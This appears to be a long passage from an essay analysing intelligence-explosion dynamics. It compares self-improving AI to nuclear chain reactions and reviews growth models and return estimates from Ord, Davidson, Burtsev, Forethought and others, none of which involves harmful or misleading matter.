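In 2008, Yudkowsky himself raised the problem in the first row. A programmer cannot apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so self-improvement would not follow a smooth, calculable curve as a uranium pile does. But he suggested that if improvements kept triggering others with some regularity, one could still ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was.

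To tell how fast the AI improves, we would need to know how long a generation lasts as well as that average. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year has a k of 1.03 if a generation lasts a year, well above the 1.0006 of Chicago Pile-1. The pile's chain reaction grew much faster because its generations were so much shorter. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore borrows the term "generation time" from nuclear chain reactions and other feedback processes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he estimates that a trip around the loop could take seconds for a better scaffold, months for a better method of pre-training, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

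This spread makes "prompt critical" harder to define for AI than for a reactor. In the example core, a prompt generation takes 0.0001 seconds, and the shortest-lived group of precursors has a half-life about 2,000 times as long. That gap lets physicists easily separate prompt neutrons from delayed ones. AI has no such gap between fast and slow steps. Yudkowsky treats chip factories as the slow step, while Pesce also includes training runs. An AI that improved through training runs on existing chips could be prompt critical by Yudkowsky's definition and still wait months for each new generation.

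Getting new chips involves several delays, so Forethought treats designing better chips and producing more chips as separate loops.

Delayed neutrons are also only a small fraction of the neutrons in a reactor, and the rest are prompt. Training runs can therefore act like delayed neutrons only if some improvements don't depend on them. If every improvement had to wait for a training run, none would be prompt, and the generation time would be the length of the run.

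Human approvals are even harder to classify, because Pesce lists them among the delays but also compares them to control rods. An approval that only makes a change wait lengthens a path around the loop, which can slow growth but not stop it. An approval process that blocks some changes lowers the multiplication factor, as a control rod does, and enough refusals can stop growth. Pesce's counterpart to the effect of heat is a permanent separation between the systems that do the work and the tests used to evaluate it, which protects the loop even when nobody is monitoring it.

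### Fast and slow paths in numbers

A small model makes the comparison exact. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of real AI development. Suppose that each unit of improvement leads to *a* units of further improvement after one month, through a fast path such as better code, and to *b* units after 36 months, through a slow path such as new chips. If B(t) is the amount of improvement in month t, then:

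B(t) = aB(t − 1) + bB(t − 36)

In steady growth, B is proportional to e<sup>ωt</sup>, where ω is the growth rate per month. Dividing both sides by B(t) gives:

1 = ae<sup>−ω</sup> + be<sup>−36ω</sup>

The equation corresponds to the inhour equation. The total return, *a* + *b*, corresponds to *k*, and the share that comes through the slow path, *b*/(*a* + *b*), corresponds to *β*. The loop is prompt critical when *a* reaches 1.

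The table compares two loops with the same total return of 1.10. The fast path returns less than 1 in one loop and at least 1 in the other.

| | a = 0.90, b = 0.20 | a = 1.05, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent reactivity | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Doubling time | 44 months | 12.5 months |
| Doubling time without the slow path | none, growth stops | 14 months |
| Doubling time if the slow path takes 72 months | 81 months | 14 months |
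| Doubling time if the fast path takes one day | 36 months | about two weeks |

With *a* at 0.90, one improvement leads to 0.9 more after a month, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten units, counting the first. Each unit returns 0.20 units through the slow path, so one chain eventually starts two new ones. Improvement therefore doubles with each trip around the slow path. A doubling takes 44 months instead of 36 because the fast steps also take time. Speeding up the fast path can remove only those eight months, much as a shorter prompt generation time barely affects a reactor well below prompt critical.

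With *a* at 1.05, the fast path sustains growth on its own. Making the delay on the slow path twice as long, or removing that path, adds less than two months to the doubling time. Shortening the fast path from a month to a day cuts the doubling time from about a year to two weeks.

The doubling time falls only about 3.5-fold between these two loops, whereas raising the example core's reactivity from 50 cents to two dollars shortens its period about 800-fold. The change is smaller for the AI loops because their slow path takes only 36 times as long as the fast one, compared with 125,000 times in the reactor. Self-improving AI could therefore pass its own version of prompt criticality without an obvious jump in speed. But if the fast path took a day, the doubling time would fall almost 80-fold between the two loops.

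### The missing premise about fast steps

Slow steps in AI research could provide the protection that delayed neutrons provide in a reactor only if the fast improvements could not sustain self-improvement by themselves, that is, if *a* were below 1. Pesce shows that training runs and chip factories are slow, but not that self-improvement would stop without them. Both loops in the table include the same 36-month delay, but it sets the pace of only one.

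He also suggests adding the delays together to find the pace of the whole cycle. This risks the same error as averaging the generation times of prompt and delayed neutrons. In the loop where *a* is 1.05 and the fast path takes one day, the average delay is about 1.7 months. Using that average with the total return of 1.10 gives a doubling time of about a year, but the true doubling time is two weeks.

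Pesce's proposal for insurers has the same gap. He wants them to ask how many months pass between generations of an AI system and how many people must approve the next version. The answers would show how long some of the delays are, but not the value of *a*. A loop without any approvals could still die out if *a* were 0.90, and a loop with careful approvals for every training run could still be prompt critical if it could improve quickly enough through scaffolding and code that nobody had to approve.

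How quickly an institution must respond also depends on *a*. Pesce cites Stein's lecture on unstable systems, and Stein's rule calls for a controller that acts about ten times as fast as the system grows. With a doubling time of 44 months, an institution would have roughly six months to respond. With a doubling time of 12.5 months, it would have less than two months, and with one of two weeks, about two days. Pesce favours insurance because premiums can change faster than laws, but he has not established which of these response times insurers would need to meet.

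Ord comes closer to defending the missing premise. He expects gains from the fastest loops to run out quickly if nothing else changes, because those loops involve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. For example, an agent could become somewhat better by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold, but Ord thinks it is very unlikely to keep improving indefinitely while the underlying model stays the same.

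Ord's argument about scaffolds is plausible, though he does not measure the effect. It also leaves out loops of intermediate length, such as post-training. Scaffolding, post-training and more efficient code might together sustain growth even if none could alone, because their returns add up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the broader question of whether software improvements as a whole could sustain a runaway loop without new hardware.

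### Returns and delays that AI can change

In a reactor, doubling the number of neutrons doesn't change k, except through side effects such as heat. In self-improving AI, each round of research produces the AI that carries out the next round. A more capable AI may get more out of each round, so the multiplication factor can rise as the AI improves. Fire is a closer comparison in this respect, because burning produces heat, which makes more material burn.

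A second invented example shows how early signs could mislead. It leaves out the slow path, starts *a* at 0.90, and assumes that the AI's growing ability raises *a* by 0.01 each month. The monthly gain shrinks for ten months, to about 57 percent of its starting value, because *a* is still below 1. It then begins to grow, passes its starting value in the 22nd month, and keeps accelerating as long as *a* keeps rising. For most of the first year, someone watching only the monthly gain would think the process was dying out.

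The opposite can happen if improvements become harder to find. If *a* starts at 1.05 and falls by 0.01 a month, the monthly gain peaks after five months at 16 percent above its starting value and then declines. This resembles a burst in Godiva or SPERT, where power peaked when heat had brought the reactivity back down to one dollar. A starting *a* above 1 therefore does not guarantee a large explosion, because the outcome depends on how fast the returns fall and how much improvement accumulates first.

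The delays in AI development can change, whereas nothing that happens in a reactor core alters the half-lives of the precursors. When the pump in the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment carried some precursors out of the core, the reactor lost reactivity, but the precursors' half-lives stayed the same.

Removing a delay from AI development is more dangerous, because the improvement still arrives, only sooner. In the loop with *a* at 0.90 and *b* at 0.20, losing half of the slow returns would lower the total to 1.00 and stop growth. If researchers instead got that half through the fast path, *a* would rise to 1.00 and *b* would fall to 0.10. The total return would still be 1.10, but the doubling time would drop from 44 months to 22, and the loop would be exactly prompt critical. Shortening the slow path from 36 months to 12 would speed up growth by about as much, to a doubling time of 20 months,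 but the loop would still need the slow path to grow.

Pesce is inconsistent about whether the delays are fixed. He first says that no cleverness inside the loop can shorten a training run or the construction of a chip factory, but later says that every delay could disappear. The later view fits better with Yudkowsky's main reason for treating the problem as economics instead of physics, which is that a capable AI or a company facing competition may look for a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium in a pile does not resist a control rod.

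Ord's analysis shows why shrinking delays matter so much. If each trip around a loop takes half as long as the one before, starting at two years, then an unlimited number of trips would fit into four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

If each trip around the self-improvement loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number of trips can fit into any period, however large the gain from each one. Ord considers such a minimum very likely. If each trip multiplied the AI's capability by the same factor, growth would speed up while the trips were getting shorter, then settle at a constant, faster percentage rate until the AI approached some limit on capability. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

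## Growth models that include the time to retrain AI

Most mathematical models of self-improving AI leave out delay altogether. As soon as someone finds a better method, the AI becomes a better researcher. The standard equation comes from the economics of innovation, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies it to a world in which AI does all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, it simplifies to:

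dA/dt = cA<sup>1+ε</sup>

The quality of AI software, A, grows at a percentage rate of cA<sup>ε</sup>, where c is a constant and the exponent ε (epsilon) depends on the returns to software research. The exponent is positive if returns are above 1, zero if they are exactly 1 and negative if they are below 1. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises as the software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

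With a positive ε, A also becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which ε is 0.39 and software, initially doubling every 4.5 months, reaches infinity in just under 17 months. They do not offer this as a forecast, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects software to become infinite. The equation must have stopped describing reality by that date. Adding the time to retrain can push the date back or remove it, depending on whether that time can keep shrinking.

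### Solomonoff's shrinking doubling time

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from examples, published an early model of this kind. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the price of computing, which was then halving about every four years. He credited this progress to a community of several thousand computer scientists. Once machines had doubled the size of that community, he argued, the price would halve in two years instead. In slightly different symbols, his equations are:

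dc/dt = sx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

The size of the research community, human and artificial, is c, with the human part counted as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and s is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. With the constant 0.1733, x doubles every four years when c is 1. Spending adds artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending then adds researchers faster.

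Any constant spending, however small, makes c infinite in a finite time. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, s is 1 and Solomonoff gives the time as 4.62 years. For a tenth of that spending he gives 11.11 years, and for a hundredth he gives 21.51 years, less than five times as long as for the full amount. Solving the equations exactly shortens each time by about a tenth of a year.

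Solomonoff thought the middle case realistic. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, but he still thought the research community was very likely to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote a similar model in which human researchers work at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, computer speed at first grows almost exactly as it would with human research alone. His solution implies that computers match the human contribution only one doubling time, measured at that early rate, before their speed becomes infinite. If speed had been doubling every two years, that would be two years.

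Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised by how little it takes to produce a singularity. His unit of time is how long A would take to grow by a factor of e at its initial growth rate. With an exponent of 2 in the growth equation, A becomes infinite after one unit. With 1.1 it takes ten units, and with 1.01 a hundred. The singularity disappears only when the exponent falls to 1.

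In all these equations the doubling time shrinks, but a discovery still takes effect at once. Doubling time is different from generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. A loop that quadruples A every six months has the same doubling time as one that doubles A every three months, but its generation time is twice as long. Ord's series of two years, one year, six months and so on is a simplified version of Solomonoff's model that treats each doubling of computing speed as a separate trip around the loop.

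### Six doublings instead of five

Tom Davidson added retraining to the standard model in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He measures acceleration by N, the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. A smaller N means faster acceleration. In the equation above, N equals 1/ε, so the example with ε = 0.39 has an N of about 2.6.

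Davidson's central estimate is that N will be about 5 once AI does all the research. Software would then have to become 32 times as efficient, which is five doublings, before progress went twice as fast. He considers values as low as 2 or above 10 possible.

That estimate leaves out retraining. To include it, Davidson divides each round of progress into two steps, improving the software and then training a new model with it. To double the pace, both steps must take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency produce an AI that does the research step twice as fast. But they don't shorten the training step, because developers normally use the efficiency gains to train a more capable model in the same time.

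Developers could instead use some of the gain to shorten training. With a method twice as efficient, they can train an equally capable model with half the computation, and therefore in about half the time. If they use a sixth doubling this way, it halves the training step but doesn't make the AI more capable. The pace of the whole cycle then doubles after six doublings of software efficiency instead of five.

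A short calculation shows what the extra doubling costs. If software at first doubles every d months, the standard equation reaches infinity after:

N × d ÷ 0.69

Raising N from 5 to 6 therefore lengthens the time by 20 percent. In a very aggressive scenario, retraining raises N from 1 to 2, which doubles the time. On this analysis, retraining always uses up one doubling, so it slows the fastest explosions most.

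Researchers can keep improving methods while a new model trains, so the two steps need not happen in sequence, and Davidson may overstate how much retraining slows progress. But he also assumes that developers can always turn greater efficiency into shorter training runs. He notes that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if they could not split the work among enough chips.

### A spreadsheet with 100-day training runs

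Davidson's second analysis gives a much larger delay. It begins just after developers have trained an AI that can do all AI research, in a run that took 100 days and 10<sup>29</sup> calculations. Algorithms become twice as efficient roughly every month, which Davidson describes as about ten times the 2025 pace. The chips used for training are now free for other work.

In one version of the spreadsheet, all of these chips go to research and every discovery improves the AI immediately. In the other, half go to research and half continuously retrain the AI. Davidson then tracks the total training the AI has received, giving more weight to calculations done with more efficient methods. He assumes that the AI's research productivity rises in proportion to this total.

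At first the total rises slowly. Over 60 days, half of the chips add only 30 percent as many calculations as the original run. Methods become about four times as efficient in that time, so those calculations count for more, but the total still rises by only about 60 percent. It reaches 2.5 times its starting value after 100 days and 13 times after 200, according to Davidson's table. (His text gives a hundredfold increase after 200 days, which does not match.)

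The delay then shrinks because the same discoveries that make the AI better also make retraining faster. Once methods are 100 times as efficient, half of the chips could match the original 100-day run in two days. The total still eventually becomes infinite, but later than it does without retraining. All times in the table are in months.

| | N = 4.3 | N = 3 | N = 2 | N = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
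| Initial software doubling time | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Time to infinity without retraining | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Time to infinity, first run 100 days | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Time to infinity, first run 30 days | 16 | 10 | not given | 3.2 |

The formula above gives 5.2 months for an N of 3 and a doubling time of 1.2 months, which agrees with the spreadsheet's 5 months without retraining. With retraining, the time rises to 16 months if the first run took 100 days and to 10 months if it took 30 days. Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long here, but in the first analysis it would lengthen the explosion by only a third at an N of 3.

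The two analyses disagree mainly because they start with training runs of different lengths. In the first, developers shorten training in step with everything else. By the time software progress was ten times as fast as in 2025, they would have cut a three-month run to about nine days. In the spreadsheet, progress is already ten times as fast but training still takes 100 days, so training holds back everything else until better methods shorten it. The 30-day results are closer to the first analysis because the runs start out shorter. Davidson considers the spreadsheet more realistic if AI takes over research suddenly, and the first analysis if it does so gradually.

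Dividing the chips may also account for part of the gap. Davidson writes that giving research only half of them increases the time for the first doubling of cumulative research from about 30 days to 60. That would lengthen the explosion even if training took no time. Elsewhere he gives both versions the same starting pace of about 35 days per doubling, so the size of this effect is unclear.

The spreadsheet may also make retraining look easier than it is, because it adds new training to old, while a model with a new design might have to be trained from scratch. Davidson mentions that the researcher Ege Erdil built a version that requires training from scratch.

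Davidson concludes from these results that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when it begins. He allows two exceptions. Developers may already have shortened training, or they may get large gains from post-training and from running existing models more efficiently, neither of which requires a new model. The spreadsheet version without retraining suits such improvements, as well as better tools and prompts. In terms of the two-path model of fast and slow improvements, that version has only a fast path, while the other sends every improvement through retraining. A real developer would use both paths, so on Davidson's other assumptions the time at an N of 3 would be between 5 and 16 months.

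### Two conditions for infinite growth

A singularity survives in Davidson's analyses because training time can fall towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what happens if it cannot. Instead of a smooth curve, Ord uses separate steps. The AI's ability after n trips around the loop is A<sub>n</sub>, and the next trip adds an amount that depends on it:

A<sub>n+1</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> + f(A<sub>n</sub>)

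This is a difference equation, and it gives the number of trips but not how long they take. Ord therefore adds the generation time of each trip, T<sub>n</sub>, so that the n-th trip ends at:

t<sub>n</sub> = T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>

Ord calls the pair a time-embedded difference equation, and proves that A becomes infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The first is that the generation times add up to a finite total even after infinitely many trips. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many shorter stages. The second is that A<sub>n</sub> eventually passes every finite level, however slowly.

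Both conditions are necessary for A to become infinite. Each trip adds a finite amount, so A stays finite after any finite number of trips. Even with infinitely many trips, A stays finite if the gains shrink so fast that their total approaches a ceiling.

Two invented cases show how differently the conditions work. Both start with an ability of 1 and a first cycle of three months. In the first case, every cycle takes three months and adds the square of the current ability. In the second, each cycle takes half as long as the one before but adds only 1.

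| Trips completed | Fixed generation time: month | Ability | Halving generation time: month | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 42 | 5.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,806 | 5.63 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | about 3.3 million | 5.81 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | about 10<sup>208</sup> | 5.99 | 11 |

If the generation time is fixed, ability stays finite on every date, although its number of digits roughly doubles with each trip around the loop. Under the smooth equation with the same rule, dA/dt = A², ability would reach infinity after the first three months. If the generation time halves with each trip, the loop completes infinitely many trips by the end of month 6, so even an increase of 1 per trip produces a singularity.

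But the second case is far less plausible. Its 40th trip would have to take about 14 millionths of a second, and ability would still be only 41. If no trip could take less than a day, ability would grow by just 1 a day from about month 6 and would be below 300 at month 15. By then, the AI with the fixed generation time would have passed three million. The loop that reaches infinity in theory can therefore be much less dangerous than the other.

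Generation times must also fall quickly enough for a singularity to occur. If the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time has no upper limit and there is no singularity, even though a million trips take only about 14 years. If the n-th trip instead takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, which is slightly less, infinitely many trips fit into about 101 years. Nobody could realistically distinguish these two patterns early on by measuring training times.

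### Growth with a floor on the delay

Ord considers it likely that trip time has a minimum, or floor. A floor would rule out a singularity, but the first case in the table shows that growth can still be faster than exponential. In smooth equations without delay, such growth usually leads to a singularity. Moravec found an exception, in which A grows like e raised to the power e<sup>t</sup>, but it required a carefully chosen equation. With a fixed generation time, it becomes normal for growth to be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity.

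Li and colleagues, who cite Ord's discussion, prove a similar result for the standard research equation. In their version, research depends on the software in use a fixed time earlier. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity. If returns are above 1, growth still accelerates, and eventually the logarithm of A is multiplied by the returns (about 1.39 in their example) once every delay period.

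Adding a three-month delay to that example and solving it numerically gives much slower growth, assuming that software was not improving before the start. When software without the delay would reach infinity, just under 17 months in, the delayed version has improved only about tenfold. Progress is still rapid with the delay, since software improves a thousandfold in between two and a half and three years, compared with 15 and a half months without it.

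If each trip multiplies ability by about the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases. In phase 0, people do the research. In phase 1, AI takes over and shortens the generation time. In phase 2, the generation time is at its floor and ability grows at a faster exponential rate. In phase 3, ability levels off near a ceiling.

Suppose that each trip around the loop doubles ability, and that the trips take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. The loop reaches its one-month floor after 22.5 months. From then on, ability doubles 12 times a year, which multiplies it by 4,096 annually. A floor on the generation time therefore limits the speed of growth, but the limit may be very high.

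Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of its growth curve. If AI made all progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, without a singularity or a rising growth rate. Institutions would have a tenth of the time to notice a problem and respond.

### Where Davidson and Ord differ

Davidson and Ord agree that a need to retrain does not by itself prevent acceleration, but their models differ in how far developers can shorten the delay. Davidson lets developers keep trading efficiency for shorter training, and his time to infinity depends on their being able to do so forever. He does not believe they could, and says AI capabilities would reach some other limit first. Ord's model includes a limit on generation time.

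The floor may matter less than it seems in Davidson's central case. Cutting a 100-day run to one day means halving it about 6.6 times. At six software doublings per halving, that takes about 40 doublings, a trillionfold improvement in efficiency. Progress could easily hit other limits that Ord lists first, such as a shortage of training data for some skills or the best performance any neural network can achieve with a given amount of computing. In the aggressive case, in which the pace doubles after every two software doublings, one-day runs would need only a ten-thousandfold improvement, so the floor is most likely to matter in the fastest scenarios.

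An infinite value in a growth model is also a poor guide to how capable an AI would become. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes on a set of tasks, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on them. That would be remarkable but not impossible, and the system could still be bad at everything else. Software efficiency has a similar weakness, because even unlimited computing power might not teach an AI skills that nobody can reliably grade.

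### The closest match to the reactor equations

In the reactor equations, delay slows growth without deciding whether it happens. A model with a built-in delay gives the same result for AI. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers a small improvement in AI's research ability and asks whether its effects grow or fade over later rounds of development. The improvement makes AI more productive at research, but only after a delay τ, when developers have built it into a new system. Meanwhile, further progress becomes harder. If ω is the rate at which the effect of the improvement grows, Burtsev's equation is equivalent to:

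ω + h = hRe<sup>−ωτ</sup>

The rate h is how quickly growing difficulty would wear away the improvement's effect, and it increases with the pace of research. R, which Burtsev calls a reproduction number, is the strength of the feedback divided by the strength of this growing difficulty. An improvement's effect grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. When R is exactly 1, ω is zero for any τ, so changing the delay does not move the threshold.

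Delay does limit the speed. Take an R of 1.5, a delay of six months and an h of 0.1 per month. The effect of an improvement then doubles in about 25 months. Making research ten times as fast raises h to 1 and cuts the doubling time to about 12 months, but even infinitely fast research could not bring it below about 10. The limiting growth rate is:

ω = ln R ÷ τ

At the faster pace of research, halving the delay to three months cuts the doubling time from 12 months to less than 7. Adding chips or researchers therefore has less and less effect, but shortening the development cycle continues to help. Similarly, in a reactor well below prompt critical, delayed neutrons determine how fast the power changes.

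R can change over time. Burtsev shows that if progress becomes ever harder near some limit, while the strength of the feedback stays bounded, R eventually falls below 1 and the amplification ends. Heat ends a reactor burst in a similar way. A major scientific advance, however, could move the limit on AI further away. R also depends on how freely improvements pass between developers. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.6 from the other's, their combined R is 1.2. They can then sustain amplification together, though neither could alone. A delay or restriction at one laboratory would affect only part of this loop.

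### What happens when the return itself rises

Power in a reactor with a fixed k grows at a steady percentage rate, but the return on AI research can rise from one round to the next. In the worked example with a fixed generation time, ability grew by a factor of 2 in the first round, 3 in the second, 7 in the third and 43 in the fourth.

A fixed delay therefore affects AI differently from a reactor. In the AI growth model, it removes a singularity that a reactor with a fixed k never had. The delay holds a reactor at 15 cents of reactivity to a steady rate of growth, but it does not do the same for AI if the gain from each retraining keeps rising. A three-month wait leaves plenty of time to respond when each generation is 10 percent better than the last, but much less when each is 40 times better. Limiting the danger would require limiting the size of each improvement as well as how often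 improvements occur.

It would also be hard to tell early on which kind of growth was under way. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Continuing this pattern forever would not produce a singularity, even though it looks explosive. Whether a singularity occurs depends on all future gains and generation times, so measurements over a limited period cannot show whether one will occur without strong assumptions about what happens afterward. Burtsev adds that AI could pass the threshold of R = 1 before anyone saw progress accelerate, because growth just above the threshold is so slow.

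Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. Their approximate formula gives about 29 if ε is 0.39, each improvement is 10 percent and the chance of error is 5 percent. By then, software would be about 16 times as good as at the start, and in their model without a delay, about two-thirds of the average time to infinity would have passed. A real observer would need longer, because nobody knows the underlying rate in advance or sees every improvement as it occurs.

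None of these models has separate returns for a fast path, where improvements do not need a new model, and a slow path, where they do. Davidson's spreadsheet uses one path or the other, Burtsev gives all feedback the same delay, and Ord combines the whole loop into one generation time. The models can show how much a training delay slows AI progress that depends on training, but not whether progress would continue if the gains from retraining stopped. Answering that would require estimating the returns from each path separately.

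## Estimates of whether software progress can sustain itself without new hardware

A reactor is prompt critical when its chain reaction no longer needs delayed neutrons. The matching question for AI is whether the software loop could keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. To answer it, researchers usually estimate the returns to software research and ask whether they exceed 1. Even if the returns do exceed 1, the loop may still need new training runs. If they don't, progress slows but continues, whereas a chain of prompt neutrons in an ordinary reactor dies out.

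### Growth on either side of the threshold

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher. The AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double software efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, which together write two papers a month. How long the next doubling takes depends on how many papers it requires.

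| | Returns of 0.63 | Returns of 1.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AI researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months taken by each doubling | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With returns of 0.63, the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles, so progress slows. With returns of 1.71, the number of papers rises by only half, and efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months. If r stands for the returns, each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

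2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

Software efficiency can grow quickly even while its growth is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and returns are 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within ten months. If returns are 3 instead, the same improvement takes about ten weeks.

Human researchers also find that ideas get harder to find, so past data can provide an estimate before AI takes over the work. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady percentage rates, then:

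returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If research input doubles every 12 months, returns are 1.5 when efficiency doubles every 8 months and 0.75 when it doubles every 16 months.

### Estimates from past research

Researchers measure efficiency by how much computing power an AI system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The research organisation Epoch AI found that image-recognition systems doubled in efficiency about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. It compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated returns of 1.4. Eth and Davidson give this estimate the most weight and also list Epoch AI's results for other kinds of software.

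Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later made new estimates for three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports these as between 1.2 and 1.9, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the ranges for two of those areas.

| Kind of software | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
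| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | not given |
| Chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
| Linear programming, a method of planning | 1.1 | not given |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but several of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The image-recognition estimates measure the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run each one.

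Eth and Davidson adjust the historical figures upwards. Better training methods, scaffolding and faster ways of running a model multiply one another's benefits, which might double the returns. New capabilities, which efficiency measurements partly miss, might double them again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they then lower to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' computing power grew every year while they made the past gains, and it would not grow in a software loop on fixed chips.

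Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the returns at around 1, possibly slightly higher. It gives the software loop a roughly 50 percent chance of accelerating by itself once AI does all the research. It also cites an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

### Chip design and chip production

Forethought applies the same test to chip design, starting from historical data in which each doubling of research input produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. If people's thinking accounts for 60 percent of that input, doubling the thinking alone produces about three doublings. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI, which might raise the figure to six. Forethought then lowers it to about four because the easiest improvements are gone, and somewhat further because experts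 think current chip technology is nearing its limits.

The argument for chip production rests on robots that can build more robots and factories. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, which gives returns of about 1. Better robots would raise the returns. Scarce raw materials could lower them, though innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

The table adds the main delays and the room for improvement that Forethought estimates for each loop. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software.

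| Loop | Returns | Chance of accelerating alone | Main delay | Possible increase in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1 | 50 percent | months to train a new model, less for post-training | about a trillionfold |
| Chip design | up to about 4 | 65 percent | many months to adopt a design and make the chips | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80 percent | years to build factories | about 100,000-fold using energy on Earth |

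The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. Forethought adds the loops' returns together, so software and chip design could accelerate jointly even if neither could alone. It estimates a 75 percent chance that this pair accelerates, and a 90 percent chance for all three loops together. These estimates are rough and ignore laws or other human decisions that might slow progress.

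Subtracting the odds for software alone leaves a 40 percent chance that AI progress would accelerate only with better or more plentiful chips. This case most resembles a reactor above critical but below prompt critical, because the slow steps would limit the acceleration. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that growth would begin at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while factories are being built, then eventually become extremely fast.

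Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues built a growth model in 2026 that describes how such loops combine. It tracks the effect of each input on every other, whereas adding up the returns assumes that the loops reinforce one another in a simple way. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains, growth accelerates if the combined feedback is greater than 1.

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1 percent better software raises monthly software progress by 0.7 percent and the computing power added each month by 0.4 percent. Suppose also that 1 percent more computing power raises the computing power added each month by 0.7 percent and monthly software progress by 0.4 percent. If only software improves by 1 percent, its monthly progress rises by 0.7 percent, which is too little to raise software's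 percentage growth rate. If both improve by 1 percent, monthly progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so both percentage growth rates go up.

### Newer estimates for software alone

In the simplest models, enough copies of a weak AI can replace any stronger researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

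Acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow everything else down. If capability improves without efficiency, a fixed supply of computing has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. These equal continuous growth rates of 92 and 86 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns for efficiency of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

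The capability estimate uses the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes 50 percent of the time. It doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software and calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting returns for capability are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

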